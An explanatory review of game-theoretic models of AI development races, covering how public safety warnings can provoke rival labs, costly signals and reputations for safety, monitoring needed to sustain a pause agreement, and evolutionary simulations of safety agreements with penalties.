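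These cases illustrate the theory more than they test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to match its predictions and because building missiles faster is not the same as building them less safely. The missile race also depended on a false claim, which suggests that a boast without evidence can provoke a rival without deterring it. This gives a developer that really is far ahead some reason to prove it.

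In both models, information arrives from outside without anyone deciding to release it, and a state cannot infer its rival's capability from the rival's safety level. But a developer chooses when to announce a safety commitment, and competitors can draw conclusions about its capability from that choice.

### A warning with two audiences

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing, a programme to help defenders patch the affected systems. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses this announcement to motivate a model of warnings that reach defenders and competitors at once.

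In the model, a lab tests its system and may find verifiable evidence of a danger. It also knows privately whether it has reached an advanced stage of research, meaning a lead that its rival could still overcome. It can then warn the public or stay silent. A warning proves that the danger is real, and outside defenders respond by reducing the chance of an accident. The warning doesn't directly reveal the lab's progress, but dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so the rival can use it to guess whether the lab is ahead.

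The rival then either keeps to its planned schedule or speeds up its next round of research. The warning gives it a reason to be careful, because the danger is now certain, and a reason to hurry, because the other lab is probably ahead. Ding works out which is stronger in an example with these values:

- One project in five produces evidence of danger. Of those that do, 70 percent are advanced, compared with 10 percent of the rest.
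- Speeding up is worth 10 to the rival if the first lab is advanced and nothing if it isn't. It costs 3, plus another 3 in expected accident losses once the danger is confirmed.
- If the rival speeds up, the first lab loses 3 if it is advanced and 1 if it isn't.
- The cost to the first lab of preparing a warning is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12.

Before hearing anything, the rival expects to lose 1.4 by speeding up, so it keeps to its schedule. After a warning, it gains from speeding up only if it thinks the first lab is at least 60 percent likely to be advanced. If the rival learned nothing from a warning except that the danger exists, it would put that likelihood at 70 percent and speed up every time.

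However, labs choose whether to warn, and advanced labs have more to lose if a rival speeds up. Let b be the value of a warning to the lab before costs, including any reward for giving it, and let x be the chance that a warning makes the rival speed up. An advanced lab warns if its cost is below b − 3x, and any other lab warns if its cost is below b − x.

With x at one half and b at 3.3, a value chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, an advanced lab warns when its cost is below 1.8, which happens 15 percent of the time. Any other lab warns when its cost is below 2.8, which happens about 23 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 dangerous findings, 700 belong to advanced labs and 300 to others, so advanced labs issue 105 warnings and the others issue 70. Advanced labs therefore account for 60 percent of warnings, the share at which the rival is indifferent between speeding up and keeping to its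 schedule.

This balance is an equilibrium. If the rival sped up more often, more advanced labs would stay silent, warnings would be weaker evidence of progress, and the chase would no longer pay. If it sped up less often, advanced labs would speak more freely and the rival would want to chase them every time. Ding's general formula for the chance of a chase, when a randomly chosen dangerous finding would be enough to provoke one, is

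x = b/b†, where b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u)

K_H and K_L are what advanced and other labs, respectively, lose from a chase (3 and 1), q is the share of dangerous findings that come from advanced labs (0.7), and u is the rival's break-even belief (0.6). With these numbers, b† is 6.6. If b is higher, labs value warnings so much that enough advanced labs issue them even when a chase is certain.

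If competitors differ in how easily they can speed up, those with spare chips will chase and others won't. The results are similar to those when a rival decides at random whether to chase.

### Paying for warnings

A government that wanted more warnings might subsidize them, which would raise b. If b rises from 3.3 to 4, advanced labs warn 18 percent of the time instead of 15, and other labs 28 percent instead of 23. But the chance that each warning sets off a chase also rises, from 50 to 61 percent.

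The subsidy at first raises advanced labs' share of warnings, which would make a warning better evidence of progress. The rival responds by chasing more often, which deters just enough advanced labs to bring that share back to 60 percent. Someone who monitored only the number and quality of published warnings would think the policy had worked and would miss the faster race. The total frequency of chases rises with the square of b, because there are more warnings and each is more likely to provoke a chase.

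The effect on accidents depends on how much a warning helps. In Ding's example, a dangerous project has a 10 percent chance of causing an accident if nobody intervenes. A warning lowers that risk by 3 percentage points and a chase raises it by 4, so warnings increase accidents overall if they provoke a chase more than 75 percent of the time. Without any warnings, there would be 360 accidents in every 10,000 projects.

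| Value of a warning to the lab (b) | Advanced labs that warn | Other labs that warn | Chance that a warning starts a chase | Change in accidents per 10,000 projects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 (no subsidy) | 3% | 5% | 11% | −2.0 |
| 2.475 | 11% | 18% | 38% | −3.9 |
| 3.3 | 15% | 23% | 50% | −3.5 |
| 4.95 | 23% | 35% | 75% | 0 |
| 7 | 33% | 50% | 100% | +7.7 |

The safest subsidy is 1.725, which brings b to 2.475. Beyond that, extra chases reduce safety more than extra warnings improve it. If a lab already bears a large enough share of the harm from an accident, it is safest to offer no subsidy. Catherine Bobtcheff and colleagues, in *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races*, reach a similar conclusion about a different kind of race, in which firms with separate information about a risky project compete to invest first. Judging by economic welfare rather than accidents, they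 find that a moderate subsidy for disclosure works best and that promoting disclosure by every firm alike may backfire.

### When a voluntary warning can be trusted to help

Without a subsidy, warnings always reduce accidents in this model, even though they provoke chases. A lab that warns spends resources preparing the warning and loses ground if the rival speeds up. Its only benefit is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too, so it stays silent if it expects the chase to add more risk than the defenders remove.

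The argument holds only if the lab judges both effects correctly and gains nothing else from speaking, such as publicity or favour with regulators. OpenAI's Sam Altman later described the presentation of Mythos Preview as "fear-based marketing". If that description were fair, the guarantee would not cover Anthropic's announcement, although the announcement could still have made accidents less likely. The guarantee can also fail if a warning protects the lab's own users while rivals' efforts to catch up endanger people whose losses the lab doesn't bear.

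Labs may all stay silent even where warnings would help. If the most a lab can gain from a warning is no greater than what a non-advanced lab loses in a chase (0.75 against 1 in the unsubsidised example), silence by every lab is also an equilibrium. Nobody warns because the rival would take any warning as proof of a lead and speed up. Ding considers this outcome implausible, because labs that aren't advanced have more to gain by breaking the silence, and a rival that understood this would not read a warning as proof of a lead. However, this is a lot to expect a rival to work out from the first warning it has ever seen.

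### Telling defenders privately

A lab could instead send its evidence to defenders through a confidential channel. If the channel never leaks, the rival learns nothing and keeps to its schedule. But the channel might reach fewer defenders. Suppose a private report reduces the chance of an accident by 2 points, compared with 3 for a public warning, and labs can choose either. With the same subsidy that made b equal to 3.3, a private report is worth 3.05 to the lab, 0.25 less than a public warning.

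Some advanced labs still issue public warnings. If they all reported privately, a public warning would be a sign that the lab was not ahead, and the rival would ignore it. Advanced labs would then have no reason to accept the smaller return from a private report. In equilibrium, the chance of a chase after a public warning falls from 50 percent to about 8 percent. At that level, an advanced lab's expected loss from a chase is 0.25, which equals its loss from reporting privately.

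Advanced labs now report 25 percent of their dangerous findings, two thirds of those in public, and other labs report 27 percent, all in public. Accidents fall by 13 per 10,000 projects instead of 3.5. Most of the improvement comes from public warnings, which are now more frequent and much less provocative. Advanced labs still issue 60 percent of the public warnings, so anyone who looked only at who was warning would again miss the change.

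In practice, competitors would have to find it hard to infer what was reported through the channel. If a confidential report led a hundred software companies to issue urgent patches in the same week, a competitor would learn something about a rival's capabilities from the patches alone.

### What happened after Mythos Preview

The week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI expanded a programme, running since February, that gave selected users access to AI for cybersecurity. According to Ding, it is impossible to tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. Wider access for defenders is also not the kind of acceleration that the model describes. Showing that a warning made a competitor hurry to catch up would require comparing the competitor's training or release dates with the plans it had made before the warning, which companies rarely publish.

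Even if the dates had moved, the cause would be uncertain, because Anthropic published benchmark results alongside its warning. Competitors could read about the model's abilities in those results and had less need to infer them from the danger the warning described. Ding's model excludes such direct evidence by design.

Another episode is better evidence that news of progress can change what a competitor works on. OpenAI reported that it began a concentrated effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. But the rumours concerned mathematics and included no safety warning.

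### When news of a lead discourages rivals

Ding assumes that a rival has more to gain from speeding up if the other lab is ahead. Much of the economics of patent races suggests that it has less to gain. Kocourek's *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (2021) studies two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a prize. A firm's effort sets its rate of making breakthroughs, and the cost rises with the square of the effort.

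If both firms can see each other's progress, news of a rival's first breakthrough has opposite effects depending on where a firm stands. Suppose the prize is worth 1, effort costs half its square, and the firms barely discount the future. Solving the model's equations with these values gives the following efforts:

| | Rival has no breakthrough | Rival has one breakthrough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm has no breakthrough | 0.36 | 0.25 |
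| Firm has one breakthrough | 0.38 | 0.67 |

A firm that has fallen behind cuts its effort by 30 percent, while a firm that finds its rival has drawn level raises its effort by 76 percent. Level competitors race hardest, as in the models of capability and safety, although Kocourek's firms face no shared danger.

In Kocourek's model, breakthroughs are secret unless a firm proves that it has made one. Revealing a breakthrough discourages a rival that has none, but it spurs on a rival that has one or makes one later, and that rival will keep its own success hidden. Kocourek finds that firms reveal immediately only when research is difficult, since the rival will probably stay behind for a long time. When research is easy, they never reveal. At intermediate difficulty, each firm would rather the other revealed first, and both may wait, as in a war of attrition.

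Two newer papers that Ding discusses also study announcements meant to deter rivals. Kocourek and Kováč (2026) examine when news of progress persuades a rival to stop its research. In Shao, Wu and Zhang's (2026) model, a milestone encourages a rival by showing that the project is feasible, but discourages it by showing that the firm that reached the milestone is further ahead. Firms announce a milestone when the discouragement is stronger.

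The disagreement with Ding depends on whether the rival can still catch up. Ding notes that if the advanced lab's lead were insurmountable, news of it would reduce the rival's investment, giving the lab another reason to warn. Leading labs would then be the most willing to publish dangerous findings. A safety warning from a developer that is far ahead might therefore slow its rivals both by confirming the danger and by convincing them that they can't catch up. The same warning from a developer with a narrow lead is more likely to speed them up. AI developers have tended to catch up with one another within months, so a narrow lead seems the more relevant case.

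Some evidence comes from real drug companies. *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures* (2024) uses data on individual clinical trials to test whether news of a competitor's interim success deters or encourages investment. The hypothesis was that the effect depends on the competitor's strength, and in some cases such disclosures did deter firms from investing in the same therapeutic area. However, a drug company can usually turn to another disease, while a company that gives up on frontier AI may have no comparable alternative.

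The size of the prize also affects whether rivals learn of a breakthrough at all. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) finds that excessive rewards for winning can lead firms to hide breakthroughs they would otherwise disclose. Developers that expect the winner to take most of the market would then be among the least likely to disclose theirs.

### Promising in advance to disclose

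A developer could also promise to disclose its findings before it knows what they will be. In Baik and Kim (2025), as Ding describes it, two competing firms decide in advance whether to commit to revealing their R&D spending. Both commit, whether they compete on quantity or price. The result shows that advance commitments to openness can suit both competitors in an ordinary market. It leaves open what would happen with a safety warning, because the firms reveal spending rather than dangerous discoveries.

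In Ding's example, the lab's option to stay silent keeps the rival from speeding up after every warning. A promise to publish every dangerous finding would remove that option. If labs kept the promise, 70 percent of warnings would come from advanced labs and the rival would always speed up. Each warning would remove 3 points of accident risk but add 4, and by the same formulas accidents would increase by 20 per 10,000 projects. If labs instead promised to report every dangerous finding to defenders in confidence, accidents would fall by 40 per 10,000, even though the private channel has a narrower reach.

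Those figures depend on a chase doing slightly more damage than a warning prevents. If defenders could remove 5 points of risk instead of 3, full publication would prevent 20 accidents per 10,000 projects. A reduction that large may be realistic for a software vulnerability that defenders can patch within weeks. It seems less likely for a danger that has no patch, such as a model that helps people make biological weapons. In that case, promising to inform a few trusted bodies would probably be safer than promising to inform everyone.

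## Theory: building a reputation for safety that rivals can only partly check

A promise to report dangerous findings, or to slow down, affects rivals only if they believe it. A developer can make its promise more believable by making a sacrifice that an insincere company would avoid. It can also keep the promise long enough that rivals expect it to continue doing so.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

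An announcement is cheap talk if a developer loses nothing by making or breaking it. Rivals learn little from it because a reckless developer would want their trust just as a careful one would. They learn more from a costly signal if a reckless developer would be less willing than a careful one to send it.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished between sinking costs and tying hands. National leaders sink costs when they pay up front, such as by mobilising troops. They tie their hands when they do something that will hurt them later if they back down, such as making a pledge that voters will hold them to.

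The Safe/Fast game shows why sinking costs may not be enough. Suppose the follower can't see the leader's choice, but plays Safe if it trusts the leader and Fast if it doesn't. A leader that will play Safe regardless gets 5 with the follower's trust and 1 without it. A leader that intends to play Fast gets 6 with trust and 2 without it. Trust is worth 4 to either type of leader, so the reckless one would spend as much to win it as the careful one.

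Tying hands works better here. Breaking the promise gains the leader only 1, so a guaranteed penalty of slightly more than 1 would keep even a reckless leader playing Safe, and a leader that keeps its promise never incurs it. But the penalty has to grow as detection gets worse. It must exceed 5 if outsiders discover 20 percent of violations, and 50 if they discover only 2 percent.

The Georgetown University research centre CSET applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). Two of the signals it lists come from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*.

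| Signal | When the sender pays | Example from CSET |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | A large investment in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, over time | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it may recover some of the money | Research into more interpretable models |

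In Quek's experiments, all four mechanisms could improve credibility when the costs were high, but reducible costs could do so even when they were low. One possible reason is that a sincere sender can recover more of the money than an insincere one. Suppose a testing laboratory costs 4.5 in the Safe/Fast game, and a developer that actually uses it saves 1 by avoiding product failures. If trust is worth 4, a careful leader builds the laboratory because its net cost is 3.5, but a reckless leader doesn't because it would pay the full 4.5.

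CSET's report also discusses Anthropic's decision to delay its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. It treats the delay as an installment cost. Giving up early customers is expensive, but outsiders would have found it hard to tell whether Anthropic was showing restraint or its product wasn't ready.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, describe two further problems with promises about advanced AI. They consider how the United States might reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The power shift problem is that a penalty that seems large to a country today may be trivial once the country is far more powerful. The type shift problem is that the country's leaders or their aims may change.

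Both problems apply to companies too. A developer that expects to dominate the economy may not fear a fine of a few billion dollars, and a new chief executive may not share the founder's concern about safety. Patell and Guest therefore also consider measures that would make the promise difficult or impossible to break.

### How a small doubt can support a reputation

The classic model of reputation involves a chain store with branches in, say, 1,000 towns. In each town in turn, a local competitor decides whether to open a shop. If it does, the chain can start a price war, and each side loses 1, or share the market, and the competitor earns 1 while the chain earns nothing. If the competitor stays out, it earns nothing and the chain earns 2.

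In the last town, the chain has nobody left to deter, so it shares the market. A price war in the second-to-last town would therefore not deter the last competitor, and by backward induction every competitor enters and the chain never fights. This seems implausible, since a chain that had already fought 100 price wars would probably deter the next competitor.

In 1982 Kreps and Wilson, and separately Milgrom and Roberts, resolved the puzzle by adding a small chance that the chain is committed to always fighting. An ordinary chain then has reason to fight too, because sharing the market even once would reveal that it is not committed. Wolitzky's *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (2024) gives the general result. With the payoffs above, a competitor stays out if it believes the chain is committed with probability greater than (1/2)ᵏ, where k is the number of towns left, including its own.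 A 1 percent chance is enough to keep competitors out of the first 994 towns.

The chain's reputation fails only near the end, when the chain has little future business to protect. A reputation for safety could fail the same way if developers expected the race to end at a particular point, such as the arrival of AI that surpasses human experts. Even a developer that had kept its promises for years would have the least reason to keep them just before that point, when its systems might be most dangerous.

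Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, showed that a reputation can guarantee a patient player nearly the payoff it would get from a binding commitment. Suppose a leader plays the Safe/Fast game repeatedly against followers who each care only about the current round. Before choosing, each follower can see the leader's earlier moves but not its current one. At first, followers think there is a 10 percent chance that the leader is committed to playing Safe.

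A follower plays Fast only if it thinks the leader is at most 50 percent likely to play Safe. If the leader then plays Safe, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability that it is committed. If that probability starts at 10 percent, it can double only three times without exceeding 100 percent, so a leader that always plays Safe meets at most three followers who play Fast, whatever else the followers believe. Even if the probability starts at 0.1 percent, the leader meets at most nine.

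If the leader values each round at 99 percent of the one before, its average payoff from always playing Safe is at least 4.88 with the 10 percent chance. That is close to the 5 it would get from a visible binding commitment and far above the 2 each side gets when both play Fast. The leader only has to convince followers that it will play Safe, even if they still doubt that it is committed.

### How long a clean record takes to win trust

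This argument assumes that followers learn exactly what the leader did in earlier rounds. In *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992), Fudenberg and Levine extended it to noisy observation. A patient enough player still gets close to the commitment payoff if observers could eventually use the results to tell its possible strategies apart. But when observation is poor, telling them apart can take a very long time.

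Suppose observers think there is a 10 percent chance that a developer is committed to safety, and that otherwise it cheats in every period. If it cheats, there is a chance d that the cheating comes to light in that period. Observers never accuse it falsely. After n periods without an exposure, the probability that it is committed is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9(1 − d)ⁿ)

A clean record raises this probability to one half in about 10 periods when d is 20 percent and about 109 periods when d is 2 percent.

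| Chance that cheating comes to light in a period | Belief after 10 clean periods | Periods to reach one half from 10% | Periods to reach one half from 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 99% | 4 | 7 |
| 20% | 51% | 10 | 21 |
| 5% | 16% | 43 | 90 |
| 2% | 12% | 109 | 228 |

If each period is three months, 10 periods last two and a half years and 109 last more than 27. In the Safe/Fast game, the developer would earn 1 per period until belief reached one half and 5 per period afterwards. Racing from the start earns 2 per period, so building a reputation is better only if the developer is patient enough. It can discount the future by at most about 13 percent per period with 20 percent exposure, and about 1.3 percent with 2 percent exposure. Few companies in a fast-moving race would be that patient, especially since the race might end before the reputation brought any benefit.

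Starting late also leaves a developer with a weaker reputation. Suppose the decisive stage of the race is 12 periods away and exposure is 20 percent. A developer that starts its clean record now raises belief to 62 percent by then. If it waits until four periods remain, it raises belief to only 21 percent, which is too low to persuade the follower to play Safe.

False accusations slow the process further. If a committed developer gets a bad report 5 percent of the time and a cheater gets one 20 percent of the time, the belief that a developer is committed reaches one half only after 13 clean periods. Each bad report cancels about eight clean ones. A developer trying to build a reputation therefore has reason to pay for audits that are more sensitive and less prone to false alarms.

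### When rivals think ahead too

The followers in Fudenberg and Levine's argument think only about the current round. This assumption may fit customers, but a rival developer also cares about later rounds. Wolitzky explains that the guarantee can then fail, even when both players want the same outcome.

The rival may come to believe that the developer will keep playing Safe while the rival plays Fast, but still suspect that the developer is waiting to speed up once the rival slows down. Years of caution by the developer can't remove this suspicion if the rival never slows down to test it. The developer may also stop playing Safe before the rival has seen enough, because it will accept the disadvantage for only so long.

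Noisy observation can help if the developer is much more patient than its rival. The rival will occasionally appear to have slowed down when it hasn't, so it can see how the developer responds to a slowdown and, over time, learn the developer's whole strategy. Another solution is for the rival to think the developer may be committed to rewarding restraint and punishing racing, so that the rival learns slowing down is worthwhile. A developer that promises to match its rivals' safety measures might hope to gain such a reputation.

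### Why reputations fade

A very good reputation makes cheating easier, and that cheating can eventually destroy the reputation. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) showed in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that when others have only noisy information about a player's actions, the player can't permanently maintain a reputation for behaviour it would rather abandon once trusted.

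Suppose observers are 99 percent sure that a developer is committed, and bad reports are again four times as likely if it cheats. One bad report lowers their belief to 96 percent. Even three in a row leave it at 61 percent, so a follower would still play Safe. An ordinary developer can therefore cheat once, gain 1 and probably lose nothing. But if it keeps cheating occasionally, it will accumulate more bad reports than a committed developer would, and observers will eventually work out that it isn't committed.

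The theorem has three main conditions. Every report must be possible whatever the player does, observers must be able to tell the player's actions apart given enough reports, and the promised action must not be the player's best choice once others respond to it. Playing Safe in the Safe/Fast game meets the last condition because Fast always earns the leader 1 more. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004), by the same economists, extends the result to reputations that the player itself can't observe.

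The result is compatible with Fudenberg and Levine's because a patient player can benefit from its reputation for a long time before losing it. Fudenberg and Levine considered the average payoff from the start of the game, whereas Cripps and colleagues point out that their own result concerns what eventually happens. An AI race might end before a developer's reputation had time to fade.

Conclusive evidence of cheating, even if rare, can also support a lasting reputation that frequent but ambiguous evidence cannot. In the clean-record example without false accusations, one exposure proves that the developer isn't committed, however good its record was. Suppose both sides play Fast forever after an exposure. An ordinary developer that cheats once gains 1 immediately but risks losing 3 in every later round. If the chance of exposure is 20 percent, the developer can do best by staying Safe forever,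 provided it values each round at least 62.5 percent as much as the one before. If the chance is 2 percent, it must value each round more than 94 percent as much as the one before.

Changes in leadership can have a similar effect. They make a company's promises less reliable, but they can also give it a continuing reason to keep them. If there is always a small chance that new people have taken over, observers never become certain what kind of company they face, so its conduct continues to affect its reputation.

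Reputation is less helpful when observers see only a player's recent record. In a model Wolitzky describes, players exploit observers' trust once their entire visible record is clean, then start rebuilding it. A safety scorecard that covered only the past year could create the same cycle.

### When the news is mostly good or mostly bad

A company's safety may depend more on skills and procedures built up over years than on what it does in any one period. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2013), in *Reputation for Quality*, modelled a firm whose product quality depends on past investment. Customers see neither the investment nor the quality, and the firm's reputation is the probability they assign to its quality being high. Quality lasts until a random change makes it obsolete, and the firm's investment at that time determines whether the new quality is high or low.

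A firm's incentive to invest depends on the kind of news that reaches customers. Suppose customers learn about quality only from breakthroughs that a low-quality firm could never produce. A breakthrough raises the firm's reputation to 100 percent, so it is worth most to a firm with a poor reputation. Firms therefore invest until their reputation is good enough and then stop.

If customers learn only from failures that a high-quality firm would never have, the pattern reverses. A failure reduces the firm's reputation to zero, so a firm with a good reputation has the most to lose. Firms invest if their reputation is above some cutoff and don't if it is below. A firm that nobody expects to invest gains little from investing, so expectations can be self-fulfilling and many cutoffs are possible.

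News about AI safety seems to come mostly from failures, such as an escaped agent or a stolen model. If so, trusted developers have good reason to keep investing in safety, but a developer that has suffered a scandal may stop. That would be worse than in an ordinary market, because one careless developer could endanger everyone. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn cite evidence that eBay sellers who received negative feedback became more likely to receive more of it and to leave the site. This fits the model, although eBay sellers risk far less than AI developers do. Independent tests that a careless developer could not pass might give developers with poor reputations a reason to improve.

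Bad news must also be frequent enough to give firms a reason to invest in quality. Suppose a firm discounts the future at 10 percent a year, its practices become obsolete every two years on average, and investing in quality costs 20 percent of what a fully trusted firm earns. By Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's formula, no firm invests if a low-quality firm would suffer a revealing failure less than about once every 32 years. If investment costs 50 percent, the limit is once every seven years. In both cases, firms would invest if customers could see quality directly.

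When no single event is conclusive, firms with nearly perfect reputations stop investing, for much the same reason that the developer trusted at 99 percent could get away with cheating.

### How much monitoring deters a secret advance

Monitoring can also remove the incentive to break an agreement, even for a party that nobody trusts. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how much monitoring two rival countries would need if they agreed to pause AI development. The leader is six months ahead. Either country could secretly resume, and the other would have a limited time, the response window, to discover this and restart its own programme.

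Gan's example gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1 if they race openly. If one country advances secretly and the other doesn't respond in time, the first gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If monitors discover the advance in time, the other country restarts, and both get 1.

Cheating gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails, so a 32 percent chance of timely discovery is enough to deter it. If monitors would discover a secret advance at a rate of m per month, and the response window lasts w months, the chance of discovery in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Deterrence therefore requires

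m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln((3.2 − 1)/(2.5 − 1)) ≈ 0.383

With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032. At that minimum, monitors would take 31 months on average to discover a secret advance. This is enough to make cheating unattractive, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent would require six times as much monitoring.

Both countries must also be willing to accept the monitoring. In the example, each gains 1.5 from the agreement compared with an open race but loses 27m when the monitoring rate is m, so neither will accept a rate above 0.056. This limit becomes a problem as the pause continues, because both countries keep adding chips and a follower that cheats later will catch up with the leader faster. The response window therefore shrinks even though neither country's AI has improved.

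| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Discovery rate needed (per month) | Each country's payoff after paying for monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

After 18.9 months, each country's payoff from the agreement falls below the 1 it would get from an open race. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this point to 31.8 months. Verifying that both countries also do the same safety research delays it from 18.9 to 25.5 months, because the agreement then makes both of them safer.

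Closely matched rivals have less time to respond. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and deterrence requires about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If neither rival is ahead, any secret progress gives the cheater the lead. An agreement can then work only if a short lead isn't decisive. With the example's costs, the agreement could last 12.4 months if a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress to build, but it could never start if six months is enough.

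The threat to restart must also be believable. When Gan gives the example the risks of a much more dangerous scenario, a country that discovers cheating would at first rather keep waiting than restart and face an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, so no amount of monitoring can deter cheating during that period. The threat becomes believable after about six months of safety research, and at the original monitoring cost the agreement can hold only from then until month 10.4.

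These results assume that there are only two governments, that monitors' findings are public and never false, and that restarting in time fully restores the victim's position. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration. Even with adequate monitoring, it remains an equilibrium for both countries to cheat. AI companies outnumber the countries in the model and are often closer in capability, which should make agreements between them harder to enforce. But companies are subject to courts and regulators, so cheating could bring penalties beyond a return to racing. In Gan's example, a fine of 1 payoff unit for a country caught cheating would reduce the monitoring needed by about a third.

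## Simulations: voluntary safety agreements with penalties for breaking them

In the example of two countries that pause AI development, a fine for cheating reduced the monitoring they needed. Companies could likewise agree on a penalty before they start to race. The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, and several co-authors have simulated such agreements and found that firms that are free to sign or stay out usually end up behaving safely when that is best for all of them. But in these simulations, signers see every breach one round later. The agreement also works best when the penalty harms the offender much more than the firm that imposes it.

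### How strategies spread by copying

In evolutionary game theory, each player in a population follows a fixed strategy, meets the others and earns an average payoff. Now and then, a player compares its payoff with another's and may copy that player's strategy. The chance that it does so is

1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap))

where the gap is how much more the other player earns, and β measures how strongly players respond to payoffs. When β is 0.1, a player copies someone who earns 10 more with a probability of 73 percent, and someone who earns 10 less with a probability of 27 percent. Very rarely, a player tries a strategy at random. The output is the share of time that each strategy prevails in the long run.

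A quick way to compare two strategies in a large population is to add what each earns against itself to what it earns against the other. The strategy with the larger total is risk-dominant, meaning that it takes over from the other more easily than the other takes over from it.

### The race

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, set up a race of W development steps between two firms. In each round, a firm that plays Safe pays a cost c and moves one step. A firm that plays Unsafe pays nothing and moves s steps. The firms share a market worth b per round in proportion to their speed, but customers discover Unsafe conduct with probability q, and the offender then earns nothing that round. Each firm's income per round is:

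| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm plays Safe | b/2 − c | (1 − q)b/(s + 1) + qb − c |
| Firm plays Unsafe | (1 − q)sb/(s + 1) | (1 − q²)b/2 |

The first firm to finish wins a prize B, and firms that finish together split it. A firm that is always Unsafe has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. Averaged over the rounds of the race, and writing "income" for the matching entry in the table, the payoffs are:

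- Two always-safe firms each earn B/(2W) + income.
- An always-safe firm racing an always-unsafe one loses the prize and earns only its income.
- An always-unsafe firm racing an always-safe one earns (1 − p)(sB/W + income).
- Two always-unsafe firms each earn (1 − p)(sB/(2W) + income).

Han and his co-authors often use b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, B = 10,000 and W = 100. With these values, a 60 percent disaster risk and a 50 percent chance of discovery, two safe firms earn 50 + 1 = 51 each. If one firm switches to Unsafe, it earns 0.4 × (150 + 1.2), or about 60.5, and the safe firm earns 1.8. If both are unsafe, each earns 0.4 × (75 + 1.5) = 30.6. Unsafe is risk-dominant because its payoffs against a safe and an unsafe rival add up to 91.1, compared with 52.8 for Safe, so it spreads even though it leaves everyone worse off.

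### When the prize is near

In this example the prize is near, meaning it is worth far more per round than the market. Two safe firms earn more than two unsafe ones if p is above 1 − 1/s, or 33 percent. But safety spreads by copying only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 percent. Between those levels, firms get stuck in a race they would all prefer to avoid. With five firms in each race, the upper level rises to 94 percent, because one unsafe firm is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones.

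Monitoring by customers makes almost no difference here. An unsafe firm racing a safe one earns 61.0 if customers never discover its conduct and 60.0 if they always do, because a firm that is caught loses a round's sales but not the prize.

Han and colleagues also tried a conditional strategy that plays Safe in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move. Such reciprocity does well in many repeated games, but it doesn't help when the prize is near. An unsafe rival gains half a step in the first round. The copier then matches its speed, stays half a step behind and loses the whole prize.

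That result depends on such a tiny lead deciding the race. If the copier had an even chance of winning after matching its rival's speed, and bore the same risk of disaster, copying would be risk-dominant against always-unsafe play whenever that risk was above about one third.

### When the prize is distant

If the race takes a million rounds, the same prize adds only 0.01 per round, and firms care mainly about current income. With the numbers above, always-safe firms have an advantage over always-unsafe ones once the race lasts more than about 2,300 rounds. At that length, the prize is worth about 4.3 per round, close to the value of the whole market.

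Monitoring now matters, and copying can partly replace it. The formulas give the following thresholds:

| Chance of discovery in a round | Disaster risk above which always-safe firms prevail | Disaster risk above which copiers prevail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 64% | 25% |
| 20% | 46% | 24% |
| 40% | 18% | 20% |
| 50% | Any | 17% |

When nobody discovers unsafe conduct, an always-safe firm loses market share to an unsafe rival in every round, while a copier loses it only once. When discovery is likely, always-safe firms do better than copiers because they take the whole market each time customers abandon the unsafe rival, whereas a copier that has switched to Unsafe gets caught as well.

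The 25 percent threshold favors copiers because its formula assumes that a copier that has switched to Unsafe never suffers a disaster, although its rival does. *To regulate or not* also considers a disaster that wipes out both firms' earnings, which is closer to the shared catastrophe in most models of AI races. In that case, without monitoring, copiers need a disaster risk above 50 percent, and always-safe firms need one above 74 percent.

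Like a conditional commitment, copying works only if a firm can see what its rival did, even if customers can't.

### Adding an agreement

Firms could also punish unsafe rivals directly. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models safe firms that can slow down any unsafe rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. This reduces unsafe conduct when the disaster risk is between 33 and 78 percent. But if punishment slows the rival a lot and burdens the punisher little, it also suppresses unsafe conduct at lower risks, where firms would earn more by going fast. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Rewarding safe partners with extra speed avoids this problem but usually reduces unsafe conduct less.

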